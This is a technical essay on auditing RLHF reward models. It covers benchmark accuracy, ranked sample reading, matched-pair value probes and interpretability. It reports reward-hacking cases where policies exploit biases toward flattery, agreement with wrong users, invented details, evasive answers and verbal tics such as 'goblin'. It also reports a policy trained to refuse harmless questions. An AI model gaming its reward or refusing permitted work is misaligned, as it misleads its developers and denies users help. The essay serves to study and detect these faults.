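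Across all the graders that Lai and colleagues tested, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained policy. When a verdict counted only if its reason was also sound, the correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. That contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. Among the other six graders, the correlation is roughly 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Gemini 3 Pro also both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the graders' reasons matched them, and the team had trained two of the six graders to do well on this kind of check. Still, the collapse is the kind of failure that a developer wants to predict, and accuracy did not predict it.

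### Evidence on the other side

Liu and colleagues got much more encouraging results from their own reward models. They trained two policies, one based on Llama 3.1 8B and one on Qwen2.5 7B, with four reward models:

| Reward model | Average on seven benchmarks | Llama policy | Qwen policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Older Skywork model, 8 billion parameters | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
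| Older Skywork model, 27 billion | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| New model built on Qwen3, 4 billion | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| New model built on Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

In both columns, every increase in accuracy comes with a better policy. The Llama-based reward model was also the best one for the Qwen policy, so a large gain was possible even across model families. This contradicts the simplest reading of *RewardBench 2*, that the reward model and the policy must share a starting point.

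The two studies may conflict partly because they measured different things. Liu and colleagues judged their policies on chat benchmarks, while the nine tasks in *RewardBench 2* cover a wider range of skills. The comparison also includes only four reward models, and their accuracies differ widely, which makes a link easiest to see. In the table, the older 8-billion-parameter reward model scores 93.1% on the original RewardBench, yet training with it made the Llama policy worse. The same reward model improved the Qwen policy by almost six points, which is consistent with Razin and colleagues' claim that a reward model's value depends on the policy.

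Accuracy also seems to predict downstream results better when the test pairs resemble the task the reward model will be used for. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs in which both replies are good in general but only one meets a particular user's stated wishes. The best model they tested reached 75.94% in its strongest subject area. They report that these scores predicted best-of-N and PPO results better than earlier benchmarks for personal preferences did. Using the same kind of user criteria to build the test pairs and to judge the policy surely helped, but a developer can do that too.

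Test pairs can also stop resembling the outputs that the reward model has to score during training. In a toy experiment in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reward model was accurate on the starting policy's outputs, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the policy changed. True reward rose at first and then fell. Refitting the reward model, with more weight on data that resembled the current policy's outputs, restored progress. *CriticHack* (2026) describes a related case in robotics, where evaluation hid a visual reward model's weakness on the subset of behaviour that training amplified. One kind of error grew while the robots' overall success rate rose.

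### Why developers still measure it

People who rely on accuracy can reply that no other check gives as much information for so little work. Running *RewardBench 2* takes about 8 minutes for a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters, whereas each PPO result needs a training run. The paper calls a decent score a prerequisite for good training, though not a guarantee. Razin and colleagues also defend accuracy up to a point. In their experiments, policies trained with accurate reward models usually reached a given level of true quality with less drift from the starting policy, and they consider such reward models less prone to reward hacking.

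A large fall in accuracy is a real warning, as the reward models with flipped labels show. On the original RewardBench, several sound models built on Tulu scored between 78% and 79%. The worst of the flipped models scored 21.9%, far below chance, and training with it lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0. Another flipped model scored 54.2%, which is close to guessing because the benchmark mostly compares two replies at a time, and its policy's score ended where it had started.

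A drop of 20 points on one data source is strong evidence of a fault, but a gain of two points on a public benchmark is only a weak reason to switch reward models. *RewardBench 2* advises developers to copy the recipe of the top model on a leaderboard and fit a new reward model, starting from a model in their own policy's family, rather than download the top model itself.

### Which defects change the number

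Held-out accuracy catches format faults most easily, provided the test runs the same code as training. If that code reads the score at the wrong token, accuracy drops towards 50% on every source. Reversed preference labels show up only when accuracy is measured against independent labels, and finding a reversal in one slice usually also requires a breakdown by source. Missing input can lower accuracy too, and that drop is easier to recognise with an estimate of the highest achievable accuracy.

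Leaked input and accidental features can raise held-out accuracy instead of lowering it. Wrong weights in a combined reward affect accuracy only if the developer scores the test pairs with that combined reward. Even when the test labels are correct, a lenient verifier that accepts an exploit may lose only a fraction of a percentage point of accuracy if the policy has hardly begun to use the exploit.

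A wrong target passes most easily of all: a reward model that favoured copied sentences was predicting OpenAI's 2019 labellers correctly.

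## What does reading the highest- and lowest-scored samples reveal?

Reading samples in order of score needs no labels and can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. For example, someone who compared the summaries that OpenAI's 2019 reward model scored highest with the original posts would have had a fair chance of noticing that the summaries copied text from them.

The developer picks, say, 50 training prompts that cover every data source and draws 64 replies to each from the starting model. The training code scores all 3,200 replies, with every bonus, penalty and sign change applied, and sorts them within each prompt. Sorting all the replies together would partly rank the prompts, because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary for each prompt. For each prompt, someone reads the top reply, the bottom reply and a random one from the middle, and writes down what the top replies share.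 At two minutes per reply, the reading takes five hours.

The middle-scoring replies are a control. If 40 of the 50 top replies open by praising the question and only 5 of the middle ones do, praise probably raises the reward. If 38 of the middle ones do too, such openings are just common in the starting model's replies.

A second reader should rank the same three replies for each prompt without seeing the scores, because anyone who knows which reply scored highest can find reasons to justify it. The prompts where this reader ranks the highest-scored reply last are the ones worth discussing.

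Reading the samples doesn't show for certain which feature earned the score, because long replies also tend to contain more headings and caveats. The developer can test a suspected feature by adding it to a reply with a middling score, changing nothing else, and scoring the reply again. A commenter on *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a post about one reward model's internals, says AI labs already do this and that it has found strong spurious features such as length.

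Before anyone reads the samples, a script can compare the top and the middle on features that are easy to count, such as the characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers counted in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026). But the script will miss biases in features it doesn't count. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five high-quality reward models still had biases towards length, flattery and overconfidence, and also favoured the styles of particular language models.

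### How best-of-N finds a rare fault

The highest-scored samples matter most because training moves the policy towards them. The reward model was also trained on few labelled examples in that range. If labellers compare random pairs of replies, only about one pair in 32 includes a reply from the top 1/64 by score.

Keeping the best of 64 replies is a small amount of optimisation, so it brings up some of the same faults that training would. Suppose a faulty reply outscores everything else. The table compares reading 50 random replies with reading the top reply to each of 50 prompts:

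| How often the starting model writes the faulty reply | Chance that 50 random replies include it | Chance that the 50 top replies include it | Expected number among the 50 top replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 64% | nearly 100% | 36 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 96% | 3 |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 27% | 0.3 |

The 2% row is the three-reply example from earlier, in which the bad reply received the highest reward. Both columns take the reader the same amount of work, but the top replies are selected from 3,200. Drawing 1,000 replies per prompt would raise the 27% in the last row to 99%.

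A fault can become much more common among top replies even if faulty replies don't always score highest. If ordinary scores follow a bell curve and the fault adds two standard deviations, a faulty reply beats 63 ordinary ones 38% of the time. A fault that naturally occurs in 0.1% of replies then appears in about 2.4% of top replies, or 24 times as often.

Training usually searches much further than this. The KL divergence between best-of-N and the starting model is at most

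$$\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which comes to 3.2 for N = 64. Ziegler and colleagues let their policies drift to a KL of 6 for descriptive writing and 10 for cheerful writing. Best-of-N would need about 1,100 and 60,000 replies per prompt to drift as far. A clean set of top replies therefore says little about what a long run will find.

### Scoring every possible reply

If the replies are short enough, a developer can score every possible one instead of a sample. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a reply. There were about 128,000 tokens for reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. They tested ten open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nearly all from the top twenty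 on RewardBench.

Two reward models from the same developer produced very different rankings. The one built on Gemma ranked "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, along with "sonder", a word coined in 2012. The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first and also scored "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The lowest scores went to slurs and words for rape and murder in the Gemma model, and mostly to fragments of code in the Llama model.

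The bottom of both lists also contained ordinary words for groups of people. In the Llama model, "homosexuals" scored lower than every other token except one piece of code. The team then searched for the two- and three-token replies that the Gemma model scored lowest, and "Jews" appeared both when the question asked for the greatest thing and when it asked for the worst. The model was therefore penalizing the word itself, regardless of the question.

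Christian and colleagues compared the reward models' rankings with those from a website where 12,515 volunteers had ranked about 7,500 things from Wikipedia. The volunteers ranked "Black people" 203rd, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. The volunteers were not a representative sample and they saw pictures, which could explain some disagreement, but a gap of more than 6,000 places is hard to explain that way. The researchers suspect that identity words appear mostly in the rejected replies of safety datasets. They did not test this or check whether the bias carries over to a trained policy.

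On the same items, the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between two reward models was 0.55, so two models put about 78% of pairs of items in the same order on average. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first.

When the question changed from "greatest" to "worst", some replies, including "depends" and "impossible", still scored well, so a policy might earn reward by being evasive. Nine of the ten models separated positive words from each other more sharply than negative ones when asked for the greatest thing, but only five separated negative words more sharply when asked for the worst. The team suggests that asking labellers which reply is better, never which is worse, may leave reward models poor at telling bad from terrible. Common words also scored higher than rare ones in many of the models, even after the team adjusted for how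 positive the words were.

One-word answers are very different from normal chatbot replies, but some of these preferences persist through reward-model training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) fitted reward models to identical preference data, yet those built on Llama tended to favour words about achievement and those built on Gemma words about relationships. They traced the difference to the original language models, so reading the preference data would not reveal it.

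### Building examples for people to judge

Best-of-N can't find a reply that the starting model never writes. An older idea is to construct the high-scoring examples directly. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, did this for simple control tasks such as a car-racing game. Their method searches for a sequence of actions τ that maximises

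$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where p(τ) is the probability of the sequence under a model of ordinary behaviour. To look for reward hacking, J is the predicted reward. To find out what the reward model considers dangerous, J is the predicted reward with a minus sign. Other versions of J look for behaviour that is new or that several reward models disagree about. The user then labels each example as good, neutral or unsafe, and the reward model learns from the corrections.

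In a navigation task, the method learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the resulting agent never entered one. Agents trained with the older methods failed 75% of the time. But the users were simulated, so the experiments don't show how well people judge such strange examples.

The number λ controls how strange the search results get. With λ at zero, the search can return text that nobody could sensibly judge. Christian and colleagues ran essentially that kind of search on longer replies, and one of the highest-scoring answers it found to "What is the best thing ever?" ended with "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" With λ too high, the search returns only ordinary behaviour and so reveals nothing. Best-of-N avoids the first problem because every candidate comes from the starting model, but it misses anything that model wouldn't write.

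*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) applies a similar idea to language. It uses the reward model as its own adversary to find its blind spots, without a list of suspected biases.

### Looking inside the reward model

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* looks for the same faults in the reward model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that splits this activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. The post's author took autoencoders trained on six layers of a 7-billion-parameter reward model, removed features one at a time, and recorded how the score changed.

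Several of the reward model's features were embarrassing. Web addresses and "I don't know" lowered scores, and removing the "I don't know" feature raised one reply's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Thanks and apologies had the opposite effect. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised the score, and so did telling the user "you're right".

Another commenter found a likely cause by counting phrases in the training pairs, which takes a few minutes and requires only the data. A web address appeared only in the rejected reply in 940 pairs and only in the preferred one in 199. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165.

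The post doesn't show that autoencoders beat ordinary reading. Removing the features rarely accounted for the whole difference in score, and the author searched only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps, out of about 155,000. The model was also old and weak. The main advantage of features is that they help check a hypothesis. Someone who shortens a reply by hand may also delete its last full stop, and the features can show that both length and punctuation changed. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds an autoencoder into the reward model so that a developer can trace each score to a small number of features.

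Autoencoders can also describe the preference data before a reward model exists. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used them and found that users of LMArena, a site where people vote on chatbot replies, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% with no loss of general performance.

### Who should read

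People reading samples will only notice problems that they consider faults. In the 2019 project, a policy mostly copied whole sentences, yet labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles. They liked an even cruder method, taking the first three sentences of the text, slightly more than the policy.

Copying did make summaries more accurate. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that the copying policy was accurate on 26 and 29 of them, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. But greater accuracy doesn't explain why labellers preferred copies to summaries written by people. The researchers suspect that some labellers checked for copying because it was a quick way to be sure that a summary was accurate.

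The agreement figures support them. Each person picked the best of four samples, so guessing would give 25%:

| Who picked the same sample | Cheerful continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |
| An author and a labeller | 44% | 38% |
| Two labellers | 38% | 46% |

If labellers differed from the authors only in being less careful, they would agree with the authors more often than with each other. This was true for the cheerful continuations. For the summaries, labellers agreed with each other more often than with the authors, which suggests that they shared a standard that the authors did not. The evidence is not conclusive, because the author–labeller figures have an error of about five points. More labels would not have helped, because averaging removes random mistakes but not a shared standard.

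So the readers of the sorted samples should include someone who decided what the model is for, rather than the labellers, and they need the source text and enough time to check it. More than one such person should read them, since even Ziegler and colleagues disagreed with each other on 39% of the summaries. They recommend asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary instead of asking which is best. Two people who disagree about the worst problem may still agree that both problems are real.

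The source text matters because a copied sentence looks like good writing to anyone who hasn't seen the original. Before training, the model opened its summary with the first three words of the Reddit post only 1.3% of the time, compared with 28.3% afterward. At 1.3%, a set of 64 samples has a 57% chance of containing at least one such opening. If the reward model already favoured such openings, they would have been common among the top-scored replies before training.

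### Language models as readers

Language models can read far more samples than people can, but their explanations of the scores need testing. He, Wu and colleagues (*RewardExplainer*, 2026) showed GPT-4o a high-scored and a low-scored reply and asked which features explained the difference. They then had another model add each feature to the low-scored reply and remove it from the high-scored one. The score rose when the feature was added and fell when it was removed for only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's explanations. A smaller model that they trained on the results of such tests reached 38% to 48%.

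That is still useful if the developer discards the explanations that fail. From only 50 pairs scored by one reward model, the team identified six suspicious patterns in the replies, including padding, restating the user's own details, and adding precise-looking error ranges. They then trained the reward model on new pairs in which the worse reply had one of these patterns. The reward model's score on a test of reward hacking rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so knowing the patterns accounted for a fairly small part of the gain.

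Language models may also find patterns that people miss. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used a language model to propose biases and refine them over several rounds. It found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favoured replies with made-up content and replies with redundant spacing, which few people reading for content would have spotted. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to turn a reward model into a readable set of grading rules, which a person can then check for unwanted rules.

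A language model used to read the samples may share the reward model's biases. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* notes that language-model judges have systematic biases and can diverge from human evaluations. Reward models also keep some preferences of the language model they started from, so a reader from the same family may not flag anything odd in the top-scored replies. It is safer to use a model from another family and to have a person read some of the replies as well.

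### Which defects a reader will notice

Accidental features are the easiest to find this way, because the top replies all have them. The developer can also spot wrong weights by sorting by the combined reward. When a bonus for brevity outweighs correctness, the top replies will be short and often wrong. With a format fault, the top replies seem no better than the bottom ones and have no identifiable feature in common.

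A reversal is obvious if the starting model writes both good and bad replies. In the running example, dangerous instructions would rank above refusals on the safety prompts. But if the starting model always refuses, there are no dangerous instructions to sort to the top, and reading the samples won't reveal the swapped labels. Known pairs don't have this weakness, because the developer writes both replies.

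If the reward model didn't see the full document, a reader who has it can catch the problem by finding invented quotations among the top-scored replies. If the reward model saw hidden reasoning that it shouldn't have, readers usually miss the problem, because someone who sees only the final answers can't tell that the reasoning earned the points. Whether readers notice that the reward model is scoring the wrong thing depends on who they are.

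Verifiers need a different procedure because most of them return only pass or fail, so samples can't be ranked by score. The developer should instead read passes on the hardest problems. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. On problems that the starting model solves 90% of the time, about one pass in 900 is false. On problems that it solves 5% of the time, 16% of passes are false, so a developer who reads twenty passes will almost certainly find a false one. Reading passes won't reveal an exploit that the starting model never attempts.

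## Can targeted probes show which values a reward signal favours?

Reading samples reveals only traits that the starting model already shows. A *value probe* tests for a trait directly. The developer prepares pairs of replies that differ in one trait and as little else as possible, then compares their scores. Unlike in a known pair, neither reply has to be better. For example, an answer that opens with a compliment is about as good as the same answer without one, and the probe measures whether the compliment raises the score.

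### Building matched pairs

Wang and colleagues define the bias of a reward r towards a trait A as an average difference:

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x, y_{\text{with}}) - r(x, y_{\text{without}})\,]$$

Both replies answer the same prompt x, so the prompt's arbitrary zero point cancels out.

Some traits are easy to isolate. To test whether a reward signal scores groups of people differently, a program can change only one word, turning "my Jewish neighbour" into "my Swedish neighbour". Christian and colleagues found low scores for some groups in one-word replies, which is a good reason to run this probe on whole replies.

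Adding flattery or false confidence to a reply usually requires a language model, which may also fix typos or smooth the prose. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, a 2025 paper on biases in preference models, handles this with two rewrites. The first adds the trait and the second produces a version without it, so both replies carry the rewriter's style. Wang and colleagues also rewrite both replies, using three rewriters from different companies. A difference that appears with all three is less likely to come from one rewriter's style.

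Length needs its own control. Suppose a developer takes 200 prompts with one reply each and makes two more versions of every reply. One opens with a twelve-word compliment and the other with a neutral sentence of twelve words. The (invented) results are:

| Comparison | Mean difference | Standard deviation of the differences | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliment against no opening | 0.40 | 1.2 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
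| Neutral sentence against no opening | 0.15 | 1.0 | 0.01 to 0.29 |
| Compliment against neutral sentence | 0.25 | 1.1 | 0.10 to 0.40 |

The interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √200. More than a third of the apparent bonus for flattery came from adding any extra sentence, and the remaining 0.25 is clearly above zero.

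Matching replies by prompt makes this precision possible. If scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 3, comparing 200 flattering replies with 200 replies to other prompts would give an interval of about ±0.59, which is too wide to detect the bonus.

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) tests whether a reward model favours the word "AI". GPT-4.1-mini wrote replies with and without the word to 1,000 prompts that the reward model had not seen in training. The reward model gave replies with the word an average score of 5.84, against 5.23 for the others, and the reply with the word scored higher in 76.9% of pairs (±2.6 points). The paired replies were similar in content but not identical, so the "AI" replies might have been better, but this is unlikely because four outside reward models gave them lower average scores than the others.

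### How large a difference matters

The formula for the optimal policy turns a score difference into a change in behaviour. With β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.25 multiplies the odds of a compliment by e^2.5, or about 12. A policy that would otherwise open 5% of its replies with a compliment would do so in 39%.

An average can also hide a strong preference on one kind of prompt. Suppose flattery lowers the reward by 0.2 on most prompts but raises it by 1.0 when users share their own writing, which happens in 5% of prompts. The mean difference is −0.14, so the reward seems to discourage flattery. But at β = 0.1, a policy that starts out flattering 5% of the time on both kinds of prompt would end up flattering nearly every user who shares their writing, and under 1% of the rest.

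Real reward models can have preferences that appear only on certain kinds of prompts. Wang and colleagues tested seven kinds of formatting on Skywork-V2-8B. The model favoured only bold text on a broad mixture of prompts, but it also strongly favoured lists on requests for how-to guides. Favouring lists is reasonable for those requests, but a probe on the broad mixture would not have shown this preference.

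Matched pairs also leave out other features that tend to accompany a trait. If the starting model's flattering replies are also its most detailed, training that rewards detail will increase flattery even if the compliment itself adds no reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that agreement with the user's stance grows when agreeing replies are overrepresented among the starting model's high-reward replies. In the paper's experiments, this imbalance predicted the direction in which behaviour drifted. A developer should therefore also compare natural replies with and without the trait, and use matched pairs to test whether the trait itself affects the reward.

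### Agreement, doubt and length in current reward models

The agreement probe by Fein and colleagues is worth copying. They kept only questions on which a reward model already scored the right answer highest, then added a suggested answer to the user's message. Any switch to a wrong answer must therefore come from the suggestion.

| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong (ideal: 0%) | Agrees when the user is right (ideal: 100%) |
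|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Ai2, Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 99.6% |

The Ai2 model would have ranked first in a probe that used only correct suggestions, but it switches to the wrong answer more than half the time when the user suggests one. DeBERTa switches away from the right answer 40% of the time even when the user has just suggested that answer, so some of its switches are probably unrelated to agreeing with the user. Fein and colleagues tried to remove the bias by deleting one direction from the reward models' internal activations, but they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong users without losing useful agreement or causing other problems.

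To test for confident error, researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When the hedge was on the right answer instead, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

The length results show that a developer can't assume longer replies score higher. Fein and colleagues had a language model lengthen correct solutions to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. DeBERTa scored the long solution above a wrong one more often than it did the short solution. Several newer models did the opposite, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

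Fixing one bias can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias shifts training pressure onto others, because the surface features that reward models rely on are correlated. It therefore makes sense to rerun every probe after any fix, including those the reward model had already passed.

### A harmlessness reward that paid for refusing

Needless refusal is among the easiest traits to probe, but researchers can still miss it until after training. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (October 2026), Lee, Cho and Park described policies trained on a weighted mix of rewards for harmlessness and helpfulness. When harmlessness had most of the weight, the policies refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt.

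The harmlessness reward came from a public reward model built on GPT-2 and fitted to the harmlessness half of an Anthropic preference dataset. Lee and colleagues found the problem when they re-scored the finished policies' replies with a second harmlessness model that had not been used in training. The first model gave the refusals positive scores, while the second gave them negative scores. This difference in sign is weak evidence because each model's zero point is arbitrary. The stronger evidence is that policies trained on the first model learned to refuse.

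A probe could have revealed this beforehand. The developer needs perhaps fifty harmless questions, each with a helpful answer, a polite refusal, and a very short answer to control for length. The probe should also include fifty dangerous requests, because a reward that never favours refusal is broken too.

A more general comparison would not have been enough. Lee and colleagues measured how often the harmlessness and helpfulness rewards ranked two replies from the starting model in the same order. The rewards agreed 26.0% of the time on the Anthropic dataset and 26.1% on BeaverTails, both far below the 50% expected of unrelated scores. BeaverTails consists mostly of harmful requests, and Lee and colleagues consider refusal correct there, though even that is debatable, since one of their examples is a refusal to name animals that people can hunt. The two rewards conflict about equally often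 on both datasets, so identifying which conflicts are faults requires looking at the content of the prompts.

### Where the goblins came from

ChatGPT's growing use of the word "goblin" is the best-documented case of a reward favouring a trait that nobody had thought to probe. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem especially alarming, and OpenAI didn't investigate them further for a few months.

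Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. At the time, ChatGPT users could choose between personalities, including "Nerdy", which was instructed to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, its responses contained about 78 times as many mentions as other ChatGPT responses.

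The instructions explained some of the playfulness, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it. The team used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

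The 76.2% figure counts datasets, so it doesn't measure how large the bonus was or how many individual replies received it. A reward with no bias towards the creatures would favour them in about half the datasets. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but 21 is the smallest that can produce 76.2% (16 out of 21). With 21 datasets, an unbiased reward would favour the creatures that often only about 1% of the time, so the result is unlikely to be chance.

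It is less certain that the word "goblin" itself raised the reward. The audit matched outputs by task but not by style, and replies that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, which the reward was meant to favour. Replacing "goblin" with "bug" in a few hundred replies and scoring them again would separate the effect of the word from the effect of a playful style.

The habit also appeared without the Nerdy personality, so OpenAI tracked mentions of the creatures during training with and without the Nerdy instructions. Both rose by nearly the same proportion, although the reward applied only with the instructions. Later training could spread the habit further, because developers reuse a model's outputs as examples for it to imitate. A search of the examples used to train GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres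 and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

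The comparison that identified the reward would have worked just as well before training, given some sample outputs. But OpenAI ran it after releasing several models, when users and staff had already pointed out the word to look for.

### Testing many traits at once

A developer can test a longer list of traits without rewriting any replies, by labelling existing ones and fitting a regression. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did this for 160,800 preference pairs from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo marked each text for 19 features. Two were the intended values, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 were features that a reward model might pick up by accident, such as eloquence and positive sentiment. They then fitted

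$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon$$

where t(τ) is 1 if text t has feature τ and 0 if it doesn't, and α_i absorbs whatever the two texts of pair i share. The coefficient β_τ estimates how many points the feature adds when the other features stay the same.

The regression was run on a small reward model before and after it was trained on this dataset. The coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while that for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training therefore led the model to favour harmlessness, as intended, and weakened its preference for eloquence, though it still rewarded eloquence.

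This comparison would expose the swapped labels in the running example. The regression uses the texts, features and scores but not the "chosen" and "rejected" columns, so the loader's swap of those columns can't mask the error. On the safety pairs, the coefficient for harmlessness would fall during fitting instead of rising.

In *SEAL*, the fitted reward model gave the rejected reply the higher score on 26% of all pairs in the dataset. This often-cited figure is easy to misread. The abstract ties it to pairs where language models disagreed with the human labels, but the calculation covers the whole dataset. The reward model agreed with the labels on the other 74% of pairs, up from 57% before fitting. The 26% consists of 18% that it got wrong both before and after fitting and 8% that it got right before fitting but wrong afterwards.

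The reward model's 26% error rate does not by itself show that it resists human values, because many of the errors may be bad labels. InstructGPT's labellers disagreed with each other about as often. GPT-4 Turbo detected no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two texts in 73% of pairs, and Revel and colleagues found many pairs indistinguishable when they checked by hand. GPT-4 Turbo's choice matched the human label on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both times, compared with 86% of the pairs it got right both times. However, GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model could share the same bias.

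Regression gives weaker evidence of cause than matched pairs do. If eloquent replies also tend to be more accurate, and accuracy isn't among the 19 features, the coefficient for eloquence includes a reward for accuracy. The labels also changed somewhat when a different language model assigned them. It is sensible to find suspicious traits with regression first, then confirm them with matched pairs.

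### Values that come with the base model

Some preferences come from the base model. For example, reward models built on Llama lean towards achievement, while those built on Gemma lean towards relationships. Christian and colleagues measured this with psychology word lists for achievement ("success", "skills") and relationships ("love", "friends"), scoring each word as an answer to 54 versions of a question about the greatest or worst thing ever. The preferences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, so the models were not just reacting to familiar words.

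More preference data shrinks the gap, but slowly. When the team trained a Llama and a Gemma reward model on the same 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed only during about the first third of training and never closed. On another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate the difference, and reward models built on Qwen still differed from the Llama and Gemma models after that many. One published pair of reward models kept a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their training method is designed to preserve part of the original language model.

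It is less clear what a developer should do about this. Neither love nor freedom is a wrong answer, and a ranking of single words may have little effect on a policy that writes whole paragraphs. A more realistic probe would use questions about careers or family and compare the scores for advice that stresses achievement with the scores for equally good advice that stresses relationships. Running it on reward models trained on the same data but from different base models would show how much of the preference came from the base model.

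### Traits that nobody thought of

Value probes find only what their designers think to test. In 2025, nobody at OpenAI would have thought to test whether a reward signal favoured goblins. Methods that generate their own list of traits to test partly address this limitation.

Wang and colleagues searched for biases in Skywork-V2-8B and found that it favours redundant spacing and made-up content. In their method, a language model reads sampled replies with their scores and suggests traits that seem to earn reward, without being told that the aim is to find faults. Other models then add or remove each trait, and the reward model scores the results. A language model proposes variations on the most promising traits for another round. A trait counts as a bias only if the reward model favours it and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judge, does not.

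The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidate traits, which came from 7 of those topics. On fresh prompts, 10 of the 17 held up for both the reward model and the judge. The other 7 failures show why any proposed trait should be tested on new data, since a search through hundreds of traits will turn up some that look good by luck.

The search that led to the spacing result started with a single typo in a sampled reply. It tested spelling mistakes, which lowered the reward by 0.40, then repeated words, which lowered it by 0.76, and then extra spaces between words, which raised it by 0.91.

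The more worrying result concerned made-up content and came from questions about events that never happened. The automated search found that the reward model gave higher scores to short, unsourced quotations from officials. The researchers suspected a broader problem and wrote a probe for invented details of any kind. These details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the invented version only 16% of the time.

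There is also some direct evidence that open-ended proposals work better than a fixed list. He and colleagues tested an older method that chooses from preset traits, and 19% to 23% of its explanations held up, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's.

However, these methods depend on the samples they start from. Wang and colleagues planted known biases, for example towards replies that begin with "Sure", and checked whether the first step proposed them. It often did, even when the bias was weak compared with the noise, but it performed worst when the trait was very rare or nearly universal in the samples. They ran only ten trials per setting, so the exact rates are uncertain.

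The word "goblin" would have been hard to catch for this reason. If it appears in one reply in a thousand, and a developer scores 64 replies to each of 1,000 prompts, about 64 replies will contain it. A program could compare scores with and without every common word, but testing 10,000 words requires a threshold of about 4.6 standard errors to keep false alarms rare. With 64 replies, "goblin" would pass that threshold only if it raised the score by at least 0.57 standard deviations. Once someone suspects the word, 500 matched pairs can detect a bonus of about 0.09 (if the differences have a standard deviation of 1). Automatic search can therefore find large biases that nobody suspected, but finding smaller ones still requires someone to suspect them first.

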